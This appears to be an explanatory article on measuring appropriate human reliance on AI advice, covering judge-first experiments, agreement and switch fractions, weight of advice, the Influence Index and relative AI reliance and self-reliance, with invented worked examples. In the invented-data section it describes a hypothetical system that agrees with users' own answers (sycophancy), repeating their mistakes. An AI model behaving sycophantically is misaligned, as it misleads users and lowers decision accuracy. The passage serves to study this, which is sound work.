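# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI when the human judges first

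## How a decision made with AI advice is recorded

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The phrase comes from research on decisions people make with a computer system's recommendation available. For example, a doctor reads an X-ray and then looks at the software's reading, or a loan officer sees a prediction that the applicant will default. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, define it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The definition includes acting because a person may spot the AI's mistake and still not dare to overrule it.

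Earlier research mostly looked for ways to get people to take more advice. But *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who accepts everything from an imperfect AI also accepts its mistakes. For example, a doctor who would have found a cancer unaided may miss it because the software did. So counting how often people follow the AI is not enough to tell whether they use it well. How much more a researcher can learn depends on what she records and when.

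### Judging first, then seeing the advice

Most researchers in this field use the judge-advisor procedure. A person, the "judge", looks at a case alone and records a first judgment. The judge then sees the AI's advice and answers again, either keeping or changing the first judgment. This second answer is the final decision.

In a 2023 experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged sixteen more without feedback. For each review, participants read the plain text, chose an answer and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The screen then showed the AI's prediction and, for about half the participants, highlighted the words that had most influenced it. Participants could then change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. Each correct decision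 earned 12 cents on top of the base payment.

The procedure is much older than AI advisers of this sort. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced it in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to study advice between people. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that they saw a gap in existing research. Research on group decisions mostly dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither fits a manager who hears her staff's opinions and then decides on her own responsibility.

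It has since become the standard laboratory method. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. They describe a typical experiment in which the judge gives an opinion, receives an adviser's opinion, and then revises their own. The adviser and judge are usually anonymous to each other, the experiment takes minutes, and the judge usually can't choose whether to receive advice. Field researchers who study advice in companies instead typically ask managers to recall how far they sought advice, which leaves no first judgment for comparison.

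Researchers had to change little to replace the human adviser with an AI. Treffenstädt notes that in many older studies the advice was already computer-generated numbers or reused from previous experiments. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 data sets, counts information from both algorithms and people as advice. With either kind of adviser, the judge sees a single message on a screen and can't discuss it. Much of the older work asks for a number, such as the distance between two cities, so the judge can move part of the way towards the adviser's answer, but with a fixed choice such as genuine or fake, the judge can only stay or switch.

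An alternative to having people judge first is to show the case and the advice together and ask for one answer. This format records no initial answer, so researchers cannot tell whether a person switched after seeing the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had people judge first and 4 showed the advice with the case (some papers used both formats in separate experiments).

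Two experiments with human advice show what is lost when people don't record a first judgment. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. In the first experiment, one group entered their own estimates before seeing those of five other people. In the second, the comparable group saw six other people's estimates straight away and answered once. The average error was nearly the same, at 76.2 and 76.0 calories. Whether asking for a first judgment changes how people treat an AI's advice is a separate question. The researchers could report that people in the first group kept exactly their own estimate 52.5% of the time, but they couldn't calculate this figure for the second group because they hadn't asked for a first estimate.

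### Trust and reliance

This record contains only behaviour, so it shows reliance rather than trust, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Schemmer and colleagues follow research on automation in defining trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable, and reliance as behaviour.

In their example, you may distrust a bank adviser but still rely on his recommendation because you conclude that it is the best option available. Or you may trust him in general but not rely on his advice this time because you think it is wrong. Trust tends to increase reliance, but reliance also depends on other things, such as how risky the decision feels and how confident you are in your own view.

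Trust and reliance therefore need separate measurements. The hotel experiment measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI", and measured reliance from the participants' recorded answers. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* instead treats the distance a person moves towards the advice as a behavioural measure of trust. This gives a graded scale where a questionnaire might offer only "trust" or "do not trust", but it also makes the bank customer who takes a distrusted adviser's recommendation look like a trusting one. Raees and Papangelis warn of a related problem, which is that a person can trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with her, without having assessed its advice properly.

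### What goes missing without the first judgment

Suppose a hospital logs the AI's advice and the doctor's report for each X-ray. On one X-ray, the AI advised "fracture" and the doctor reported a fracture. She may have missed the fracture until she saw the AI's advice, or she may have seen it without help. The log entry would be the same in either case, so it doesn't show whether she followed the AI.

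Schemmer and colleagues say the first judgment should be recorded mainly because, without it, a researcher cannot tell a person who recognised good advice from one who already agreed with it. The researcher also cannot tell whether a doctor who accepted an AI's wrong diagnosis was talked out of a correct one or was unable to make the correct diagnosis in the first place. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between these two mistakes.

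In a numerical example from their 2022 paper, an AI gives advice on 20 cases and is right in 10. The person's first judgments are also right in 10 cases, and 8 of those happen to be cases where the AI is right too. Her accuracy on the cases with correct advice will then look high, whether or not she can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose the example has only two possible answers and the person ignores the advice completely. On the 10 cases with correct advice, she agrees with the AI 8 times because she is right 8 times on her own. On the 10 cases with wrong advice, she is right twice and wrong 8 times, and with only two possible answers, each of her wrong answers matches the AI's. Her final answer therefore matches the AI's in 16 of the 20 cases, and in a log of advice and final decisions she would look like a heavy user of the advice.

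### The eight patterns

A first judgment, a piece of advice and a final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Raees and Papangelis write each combination as a three-digit pattern code, in that order, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. For example, 011 means that the first judgment was wrong but the advice and the final decision were correct. In the table below, a doctor decides whether a wrist X-ray shows a fracture, and the wrist is broken in every row.

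| Pattern code | Kind of case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | Conflict | The doctor sees no fracture. The AI flags one. She looks again and reports it. |
| 010 | Conflict | The doctor sees no fracture. The AI flags one. She takes it for a shadow and reports a healthy wrist. |
| 101 | Conflict | The doctor sees the fracture. The AI finds none. She reports the fracture anyway. |
| 100 | Conflict | The doctor sees the fracture. The AI finds none. She gives way and reports a healthy wrist. |
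| 000 | Confirmation | The doctor sees no fracture. The AI finds none either. She reports a healthy wrist. |
| 001 | Confirmation | The doctor sees no fracture. The AI finds none either. On a second look she notices it after all and reports it. |
| 111 | Confirmation | The doctor sees the fracture. The AI flags it too. She reports it. |
| 110 | Confirmation | The doctor sees the fracture. The AI flags it too. She talks herself out of it and reports a healthy wrist. |

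A decision is a conflict case if the advice differs from the person's first judgment and a confirmation case if the two match. Schemmer and colleagues leave the four confirmation patterns out of their reliance measures. Some experiments leave out confirmation cases altogether. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, a study of two-answer decisions with a machine-learning adviser, participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first decision. They never saw the AI agree with a mistake, so the study cannot measure how such agreement affects people.

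The codes only work if somebody eventually learns the right answer. The right answers for the hotel reviews were known because crowd workers had written the fake ones for an earlier research project. A later scan might show whether an X-ray was read correctly. But Bailey and colleagues note that some judgments people take advice on, such as ratings of a service provider, need not have a single correct answer, and the codes can't be applied to those that don't.

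How often each pattern occurs also depends on which cases the experimenter picks. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those the participants saw. Otherwise they would have collected very few cases with wrong advice. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the pattern counts don't predict how often each pattern would occur with an ordinary set of reviews.

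When there are three or more possible answers, the record has to include the answers themselves as well as whether each was right. Suppose a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, but the doctor reads it as heart failure and the AI suggests a tumour. This is a conflict, but the code starts with 00 because both are wrong. The full code is 000 whether the doctor switches to "tumour" or stays with heart failure. It would also be 000 if the AI had suggested heart failure and she had kept her answer. When there are only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same, so the first two digits are enough to separate conflict (01 and 10) from confirmation (00 and 11).

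### Two invented AI systems

In an invented example, one group of users makes 1,000 decisions with AI system A and another makes 1,000 with system B. Each decision has two possible answers. In both groups, 600 of the users' first judgments are right and 400 are wrong. Each system gives correct advice in 750 of its 1,000 cases.

| Pattern code (invented data) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 180 | 96 |
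| 010 | 120 | 64 |
| 000 | 100 | 240 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| **All wrong first judgments** | **400** | **400** |
| 111 | 450 | 590 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 105 | 7 |
| 100 | 45 | 3 |
| **All right first judgments** | **600** | **600** |

The zeros mean that no user changes an answer the AI has confirmed. Real people occasionally do, but leaving those cases out keeps the arithmetic simple.

Both systems give correct advice in 750 of the 1,000 cases, but they differ in which cases they get right. System A's accuracy does not depend on the user's answer. It is right in 300 of the 400 cases where the user starts out wrong and in 450 of the 600 where the user starts out right, which is 75% of each group. System B tends to agree with the user's answer, as a chatbot might if the user typed in her own reading before asking for a second opinion. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. System B is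 right in 590 of the 600 cases where the user starts out right, but in only 160 of the 400 where she starts out wrong.

One consequence is that B's users meet far less disagreement. The table holds 450 conflict cases for A and only 170 for B.

Final accuracy also differs, although the invented users began equally well and the advice was correct equally often. With A, the users correct 180 wrong first judgments and change 45 right ones to wrong, so the number of correct answers rises from 600 to 735, a final accuracy of 73.5%. With B, they correct 96 wrong judgments and change 3 right ones to wrong, so the number rises from 600 to 693, a final accuracy of 69.3%.

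## Agreement, switching and the weight given to advice

Final accuracy shows how often users end up right, but not how much they used the advice. Several measures capture this by comparing a person's answers with the AI's, regardless of whether either was correct. A bank could therefore calculate them on the day its loan officers decide, long before anyone knows which borrowers will default. However, good and bad uses of advice can produce the same score.

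### Agreement fraction and switch fraction

The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that end up matching the advice:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

In the invented data, system A's users end up agreeing with the AI in 775 of 1,000 cases (patterns 011, 111, 000 and 100), or 77.5%. System B's users do so in 929 cases, or 92.9%.

Most of that agreement existed before the advice appeared. A's users matched the AI in 550 cases on their first judgment, and B's users in 830. The agreement fraction doesn't include the first judgment, so the person in the earlier 20-case example would score 80% despite ignoring the advice completely.

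The switch fraction avoids this problem by looking only at conflict cases:

switch fraction = conflict cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ all conflict cases

A's users switch in 225 of their 450 conflict cases (180 with pattern 011 and 45 with pattern 100), so their switch fraction is 50%. B's users switch in 99 of 170, or 58%.

If nobody abandons an answer the AI has confirmed, the agreement fraction is the share of cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, plus the share of conflict cases multiplied by the switch fraction. This gives 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.775 for A and 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.58 = 0.929 for B. The agreement fraction can therefore rise even though people are no more willing to change their minds, because the advice differs from their first answers less often.

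### The speed-dating experiments

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach defined both fractions as measures of trust in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They wanted to know whether people follow a model more when told it is very accurate, and whether that claim still matters once people have seen how the model performs.

Their participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read about real speed-dating encounters. Each description covered the two people, what one of them wanted in a partner and how that person rated the other. Participants predicted whether that person wanted a second date, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their own. They did this forty times. After the first twenty, a screen showed how accurate they and the model had been.

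In the first experiment, with 1,994 participants, the researchers told some groups that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave other groups no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for the forty encounters in the experiment. All participants saw the same encounters and predictions, and the feedback screen always showed that the model had been 80% accurate. So any systematic difference in how often the groups followed the model had to come from the stated accuracy.

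Before the feedback screen, participants generally followed the model more if they had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch fraction between participants and 3.6% of the variation in agreement fraction. After the feedback, these figures fell to 1.4% and 0.7%. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, which half the groups received, made no detectable difference.

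The second experiment, with 757 participants, varied the accuracy that people observed. When the feedback screen showed 100% accuracy, people still switched more often if they had been told the accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. When the screen showed 55%, there was no significant difference.

In the third experiment, 1,042 participants saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first twenty encounters right, and then all saw the same predictions for the remaining twenty. A better record led people to follow the model more, whether they had been told its accuracy was 50% or 90%. This time the stated accuracy still mattered even after a 55% record. Yin and colleagues suspect this was because 50% and 90% are further apart than the 60% and 90% used in the second experiment.

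Participants also rated their trust from one to ten, and the ratings showed much the same pattern as the two fractions. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that trust is hard to isolate, and that surprise or confusion at the gap between the claimed and observed accuracy may also have affected participants' behaviour.

More switching was probably good in their first experiment, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants were at least as accurate as the model in the first half. More switching isn't always good, however. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same task and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. In four of the eight groups, the model was right on only 11 of the first 20 encounters (55%), while participants' own first judgments in that half were right 53.6% of the time on average.

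When the person and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Accuracies of 55% and 53.6% therefore mean that each was right in about half of the conflict cases. In these groups, people who heard that the model was 90% accurate had a switch fraction 5.5 percentage points higher than people who heard 60%. Rechkemmer and Yin reasonably treat a larger switch fraction as a sign of more trust. But unless people were good at choosing when to switch, the extra switches would have lost about as many correct answers as they gained, so more trust in this model would have done little to improve accuracy.

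### How researchers use the fractions now

Researchers now tend to report the two fractions alongside other measures. Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review covers 22 studies. They count eight that report an agreement fraction and eight that report a switch fraction, although their list of measures names only seven studies for the switch fraction. These counts don't show how common the fractions are overall, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Raees and Papangelis class both fractions as measures of reliance, and say that neither captures whether the reliance was appropriate.

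The review includes *Knowing About Knowing*, in which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. People who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. A count of switches alone could not show that this was a mistake, since relying less on an AI is a mistake only when its advice is worth taking. According to the review, the study reports both fractions along with measures that take correctness into account.

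Groups with the same switch fraction can get very different results. System A's users go from 600 correct answers to 735. Suppose a second group of invented users gets the same advice, makes the same first judgments and also switches in 225 of the 450 conflict cases.

The AI is right in 300 of the conflict cases and wrong in 150. If this second group switches only when the AI is right, it gains 225 correct answers and finishes with 825. If it switches in all 150 cases where the AI is wrong and in 75 where the AI is right, it finishes with 525, fewer than it started with. The switch fraction is 50% either way, but final accuracy can be anywhere from 52.5% to 82.5%. To narrow this range, a researcher has to take into account which side was right in each conflict, for example by calculating accuracy on the conflict cases alone.

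### Different formulas under the same name

A reader comparing switch fractions from two papers should first check what each paper divides by. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, a 2026 framework for measuring the effect of AI advice, define a measure called deference strength:

deference strength = changes that lead to agreement with the AI ÷ all recommendations given

The paper states that this measure is also known as switch fraction. But Yin and colleagues' switch fraction divides by conflict cases only, as the paper correctly states in its survey of earlier measures.

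Deference strength and the switch fraction rank the two invented systems in opposite orders. Deference strength is 225 ÷ 1,000 = 22.5% for A and 99 ÷ 1,000 = 9.9% for B, whereas the switch fraction was lower for A (50%) than for B (58%). B's users are slightly more likely to switch when the AI contradicts them, but B contradicts its users much less often than A does.

"Switch rate" is also ambiguous. Campagner and colleagues use it in one place for the switch fraction, and in another for the number of answer changes caused by the advice, divided by the total number of recommendations. The second definition counts the change when a doctor drops "heart failure" after the AI suggests a tumour and then settles on pneumonia, even though she hasn't adopted the AI's answer. The main text of Raees and Papangelis's review describes the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions in which users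 change their first answer, but its appendix divides by the number of initial disagreements.

Campagner and colleagues object that rates calculated on a subset of cases, rather than on all of them, are harder to interpret and usually have wider confidence intervals because they rest on fewer observations. System B's 58% switch fraction is based on only 170 conflict cases. If the decisions are independent, its 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, compared with about ±2 points for the system's 9.9% deference strength, which is calculated on all cases.

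But 2 points is a larger share of 9.9 than 7 is of 58, so the second estimate is less precise relative to its size. The switch fraction measures how people respond to being contradicted, while deference strength also depends on how often they are contradicted. Both are worth knowing, ideally under separate names.

### Weight of advice

When people answer with a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the quantity that Bailey and colleagues pooled in their meta-analysis:

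weight of advice = |final decision − first judgment| ÷ |advice − first judgment|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. Suppose you estimate that two cities are 400 km apart, the AI says 600 km and you settle on 450. You have moved 50 km out of a possible 200, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if you had kept your estimate and 1 if you had adopted the AI's. The weight doesn't depend on the true distance. If the cities are really 390 km apart, moving towards the advice made your answer worse, but the weight is still 0.25.

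The bars also hide the direction of the move. If you had gone down to 350 km, away from the advice, the result would again be 0.25, but without the bars it would be −0.25. Campagner and colleagues write that a negative weight of advice suggests the person discarded the advice, but the formula they print has the bars and so can never give a negative value.

Now suppose the AI also says 400 km. The distance between the advice and your first judgment is zero, so the weight of advice is undefined whether you keep your answer (0 ÷ 0) or move to 420 km (20 ÷ 0). A researcher has to leave such cases out or invent a rule for them. The numerical measure therefore loses cases where the AI confirms your first judgment, just as the switch fraction does. Near-matches can also produce extreme values. If the AI says 401 km and you move to 411 km, the weight of advice is 11.

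The formula also works for a choice between two fixed answers if one is coded as 0 and the other as 1. In a conflict case, the advice and the first judgment are then always 1 apart, so a person who switches scores 1 and a person who stays scores 0. The average over all conflict cases is therefore the switch fraction, which is 0.50 for system A and 0.58 for system B.

Campagner and colleagues describe the weight of advice together with a related measure, the weight of own estimate, which is |advice − final decision| ÷ |advice − first judgment|. They give a score of 1 when the first and final decisions both differ from the AI's answer, and 0 when the final decision matches it. These values are right for the weight of own estimate but reversed for the weight of advice. Anyone who followed their description would report the users who switch least as the most compliant. When the AI confirms the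 first judgment and the person keeps it, both formulas give 0 ÷ 0.

### The Influence Index

The Influence Index, which Campagner and colleagues propose as a measure of how persuasive the AI's support is, compares agreement before and after the advice:

Influence Index = chance-corrected agreement of final decisions with the AI − chance-corrected agreement of first judgments with the AI

The correction is there because two sources can often agree by luck. If a doctor and an AI each call 90% of X-rays healthy, but do so at random, they will still match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, work out how far the observed agreement exceeds this level as a share of the most it could exceed it:

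chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

We can't calculate the index from the pattern codes alone, because they record whether an answer was right but not which answer it was. We therefore assume that the users and the AI in the invented data each give the two possible answers equally often, before and after the advice, so chance agreement is 50%. For system A, observed agreement rises from 55% to 77.5% and corrected agreement from 0.10 to 0.55, so the Influence Index is 0.45. For system B, observed agreement rises from 83% to 92.9% and corrected agreement from 0.66 to 0.86, so the index is 0.20.

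So B has the higher agreement fraction, but its advice influenced people less. Campagner and colleagues found a similar contrast in real diagnoses. Doctors' final agreement with the AI was 72% for spinal X-rays and 71% for knee MRI scans, but the index was 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the MRIs.

Unlike the switch fraction, the index changes when people abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed, because this lowers their agreement with the AI. When they keep a confirmed answer, right or wrong, the case adds the same amount to observed agreement before and after the advice. The subtraction therefore cancels out the 240 cases in which system B repeats a user's mistake and the user keeps the wrong answer.

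## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The switch fraction treats every change of mind alike. Schemmer and colleagues instead split the conflict cases by who was right, the person or the AI, and count the good outcomes in each part:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = 011 ÷ (011 + 010)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = 101 ÷ (101 + 100)

Each code stands for the number of cases with that pattern. RAIR is the share of cases in which the person accepts the correction, counting only cases where the first judgment was wrong and the advice was correct. RSR is the share of cases in which the person keeps the correct answer, counting only cases where the first judgment was correct and the advice was wrong.

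Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. RAIR falls below 1 when people under-rely on the AI by rejecting a correction they needed (010), and RSR falls below 1 when they over-rely on it by giving up a correct answer to follow wrong advice (100).

In the invented data, users of both systems have a RAIR of 60% (180 ÷ 300 for A, 96 ÷ 160 for B) and an RSR of 70% (105 ÷ 150 for A, 7 ÷ 10 for B). However, A's users finish with 735 correct answers and B's with 693.

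### Why the two measures belong together

A person can easily get a perfect score on one measure by giving up on the other. Someone who adopts the AI's answer in every conflict has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always keeps their own answer has the reverse.

Now suppose a person switches at random in 30% of conflicts. She accepts 30% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so her RAIR is 30% and her RSR is 70%. The two scores add up to 100% whatever rate she picks. A total above 100% therefore means a person switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The invented users' total is 130%, because they switch in 60% of the conflicts where the AI is right and in 30% of those where it is wrong.

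RAIR and RSR distinguish groups that have the same switch fraction. Among the possible groups that switch to system A's answer in half of the conflicts, the most accurate has a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 100%, while the least accurate has a RAIR of 25% and an RSR of 0%.

The total shouldn't replace the two separate rates, though, because it can be the same for groups with opposite problems. A group with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 40% follows the AI too readily, while a group with a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 90% sticks with its own judgments too often.

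### Accuracy on conflict cases

Researchers who want one number can use accuracy on the conflict cases:

accuracy on conflict cases = conflict cases that end correct ÷ all conflict cases

The final answer is correct in (180 + 105) ÷ 450 = 63.3% of conflicts for A and (96 + 7) ÷ 170 = 60.6% for B. When there are only two possible answers, this share is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often the AI and the human are each right in a conflict. RAIR gets two thirds of the weight for A and 94% for B, because the AI is right in those shares of their conflicts.

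The same weights can be used to calculate how much accuracy users lost by not always switching to the AI's advice. If A's users had switched in every conflict, they would have been right in 66.7% of them, slightly more than the actual 63.3%. B's users would have been right in 94.1% instead of 60.6%, because B's advice rarely conflicts with their initial judgments, and those judgments are nearly always wrong when it does.

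### When the team beats both of its members

Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of scores the "appropriateness of reliance". They use "appropriate reliance" for a separate yes-or-no test of performance, which people pass if their final decisions are more accurate than both their own first judgments and the AI's advice.

Campagner and colleagues confuse the appropriateness of reliance with the yes-or-no test. They criticise the appropriateness of reliance for taking only the values 0 and 1, and print a formula that gives 1 only if RAIR and RSR are both perfect. In the original paper, the appropriateness of reliance is the pair of RAIR and RSR, and perfect scores are just its theoretical optimum. The yes-or-no test doesn't require scores nearly that high.

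Both invented groups still fail this test. A's users improve from 60% to 73.5% and B's from 60% to 69.3%, but either AI alone would have been right 75% of the time. The advice could still be useful, since a hospital that can't let the software decide alone would benefit from a gain of 13.5 percentage points.

Schemmer and colleagues also give a shortcut for the test. It assumes that people keep every answer the AI confirms, and it requires that

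RSR × (cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases with a wrong first judgment and correct advice)

The left side is the number of cases coded 101, where the person decides correctly despite wrong AI advice. The right side is the number coded 010, where she doesn't follow correct advice. The left side would have to be larger, but it is smaller for both A (105 against 120) and B (7 against 64).

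But the shortcut only checks whether the team beats the AI. To beat the person's first judgments too, the team needs more 011 cases than 100 cases, meaning that the advice corrects more answers than it spoils. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, one group's final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the group's first judgments.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues used the two measures to test whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. They randomly assigned each of the 200 people who sorted hotel reviews to one of two groups. After they excluded one person who had failed a check, 100 people remained in the group that saw only the AI's prediction and 99 in the group that also saw the highlighted words. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. The AI classified eight of the sixteen reviews correctly and eight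 incorrectly, and each set of eight had four genuine and four fake reviews.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy of first judgments | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The difference in RAIR was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). In a second analysis, which estimated the effects of explanations and trust together, the RAIR difference met only a looser threshold of 0.1. The difference in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54).

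After receiving the AI's advice, the group without explanations became 1.56 percentage points less accurate, while the group with explanations became 2.45 points more accurate. These changes differed significantly (p = 0.02), but the groups' final accuracies did not. The group with explanations was less accurate in its first judgments, which accounts for 1.65 of the 4 points between the two changes.

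Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. People who switched at random in 29% of conflicts would have a RAIR of 29% and an RSR of 71%, almost the same as the group without explanations. That group's RAIR and RSR add up to 101.5%, compared with 100% for random switching, so its high RSR mostly reflects reluctance to switch. With highlighted words the sum is 108.3%, which is better but still far below the invented users' 130%.

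The researchers also argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would have lowered RSR. RSR did fall, by 2.4 points. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 4 points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 5-point rise. A 10-point fall would be about as large as the rise in RAIR.

The accuracy figures are better evidence for their argument. The AI was right about only half of these reviews, so following it indiscriminately would have lowered people's accuracy towards 50%. Instead, accuracy rose in the group with explanations.

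Neither group's final decisions were significantly more accurate than its first judgments, so neither passed the yes-or-no test. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews, which leaves them little knowledge for checking the AI. They also suspect that committing to an answer made people reluctant to change it, which would help explain the low RAIR.

Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to accept any advice, good or bad.

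### Conflicting results on the same task

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used the same collection of hotel reviews, a similar screen and the same two measures. Its 302 participants each judged 24 reviews, and the AI was again right about half of them. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlighted words and a third read explanations written by ChatGPT.

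Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The first paid 50 cents for a correct decision. The second also took away 80 cents for a wrong one. The third paid the 50 cents only if the participant answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Under the first rule, people who saw highlighted words had a lower RAIR than people who saw no explanation, the opposite of what Schemmer and colleagues found. In Haduong and Smith's statistical models, explanations had no clear effect on RAIR but were associated with a lower RSR. The results for trust were also reversed. More trusting participants had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR.

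Haduong and Smith suggest that the highlighting put people off because it looked arbitrary. It could mark the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review, while participants were looking for typos and odd grammar. But Schemmer and colleagues had used the same highlighting method on a similar classifier, so this can't easily explain why the two experiments disagree. It is still unclear whether highlighted words raise RAIR on this task.

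Measuring both RAIR and RSR helps interpret the effect of the time limit. Among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, both dropped significantly under the limit, which means people became worse at telling which advice to take. Haduong and Smith think that people in a hurry relied more on the AI, and one participant said the same, but relying more on the AI should raise RAIR while lowering RSR.

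He and colleagues applied measures of this kind to their logic questions. People who overestimated themselves relied too little on the AI, so the researchers tried a tutorial that showed participants the right answers and explained why their own were wrong. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse in both reliance and performance. The researchers suspect that the tutorial made them feel superior to the AI.

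Their questions had several answer options, which makes RSR harder to interpret. A person who starts with the correct answer and receives wrong advice may switch to a third option, which lowers her RSR just as following the AI would. When she and the AI give different wrong answers, the case counts as a conflict but doesn't count towards either measure.

### From the two scores to final accuracy

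The human's first judgment and the AI's advice can each be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of case. Each kind contributes its share of all cases multiplied by the fraction of those cases that end correct, and final accuracy is the sum of the four contributions.

| First judgment | Advice | Share of A's cases | Share of B's cases | How often it ends correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 30% | 16% | 60% (RAIR) |
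| Correct | Wrong | 15% | 1% | 70% (RSR) |
| Correct | Correct | 45% | 59% | 100% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10% | 24% | 0% |

For A, this gives 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.735. For B, it gives 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.59 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.693. The last column is the same for both systems, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from how often each kind of case occurs.

The same RAIR and RSR can even accompany a loss of accuracy. Suppose a group of experts is right in 800 of 1,000 first judgments and uses an AI that is right in 650. In 100 cases the expert is wrong and the AI is right, and in 250 the expert is right and the AI is wrong. With a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 70%, the experts correct 60 answers and change 75 from right to wrong. They finish with 785 correct answers, 15 fewer than they started with.

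If people keep the answers that the AI confirms, then

change in accuracy = RAIR × (share of cases with a wrong first judgment and correct advice) − (1 − RSR) × (share of cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice)

A paper that reports RAIR and RSR should therefore also report these two shares. Without them, a reader can't tell whether people's answers got better or worse.

### What the amount of reliance reveals about accuracy

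*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a researcher can learn about decision accuracy from only how often people follow the AI and how often the AI is right. The analysis covers tasks with two possible answers in which the advice appears together with the case and the AI does better than chance.

In their example, an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. If she follows exactly the 7 correct ones, she gets all 10 cases right. If her 3 refusals all fall on correct recommendations, she gets only 4 right. In general, the limits are:

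highest possible accuracy = 100% − |AI accuracy − share of advice followed|

lowest possible accuracy = |AI accuracy + share of advice followed − 100%|

People who reject an AI's advice too often will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose which advice to reject. With an AI that is 90% accurate, this applies to anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations. With a 70% accurate AI, the threshold is 40%.

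Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the expected accuracy of someone who can't tell good advice from bad. If she follows 70% of the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI, she will be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Her expected accuracy rises as she follows more of them, and reaches the AI's 70% if she follows them all. So an explanation or a training course can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often, without teaching them anything about when it is wrong, and accuracy alone won't show that this has happened.

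Their formulas give an odd result for the invented systems. A's users agree with the AI in 77.5% of their final decisions, so their accuracy must lie between 52.5% and 97.5%. If they agreed with the same number of recommendations at random, their accuracy would average 63.8%, but it is 73.5%. B's users agree in 92.9% of their final decisions, so their accuracy must lie between 67.9% and 82.1%. Random agreement would give them 71.5% on average, but their accuracy is only 69.3%.

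B's users respond just as A's users do whenever the AI contradicts them, but by this standard they are worse than chance at telling good advice from bad. This is because the calculation counts the 240 cases in which B repeats their own mistake as cases of following wrong advice. RAIR and RSR separate people's response to a contradiction from their initial mistakes, but they do so by leaving out those 240 cases.

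### Few cases and different cases

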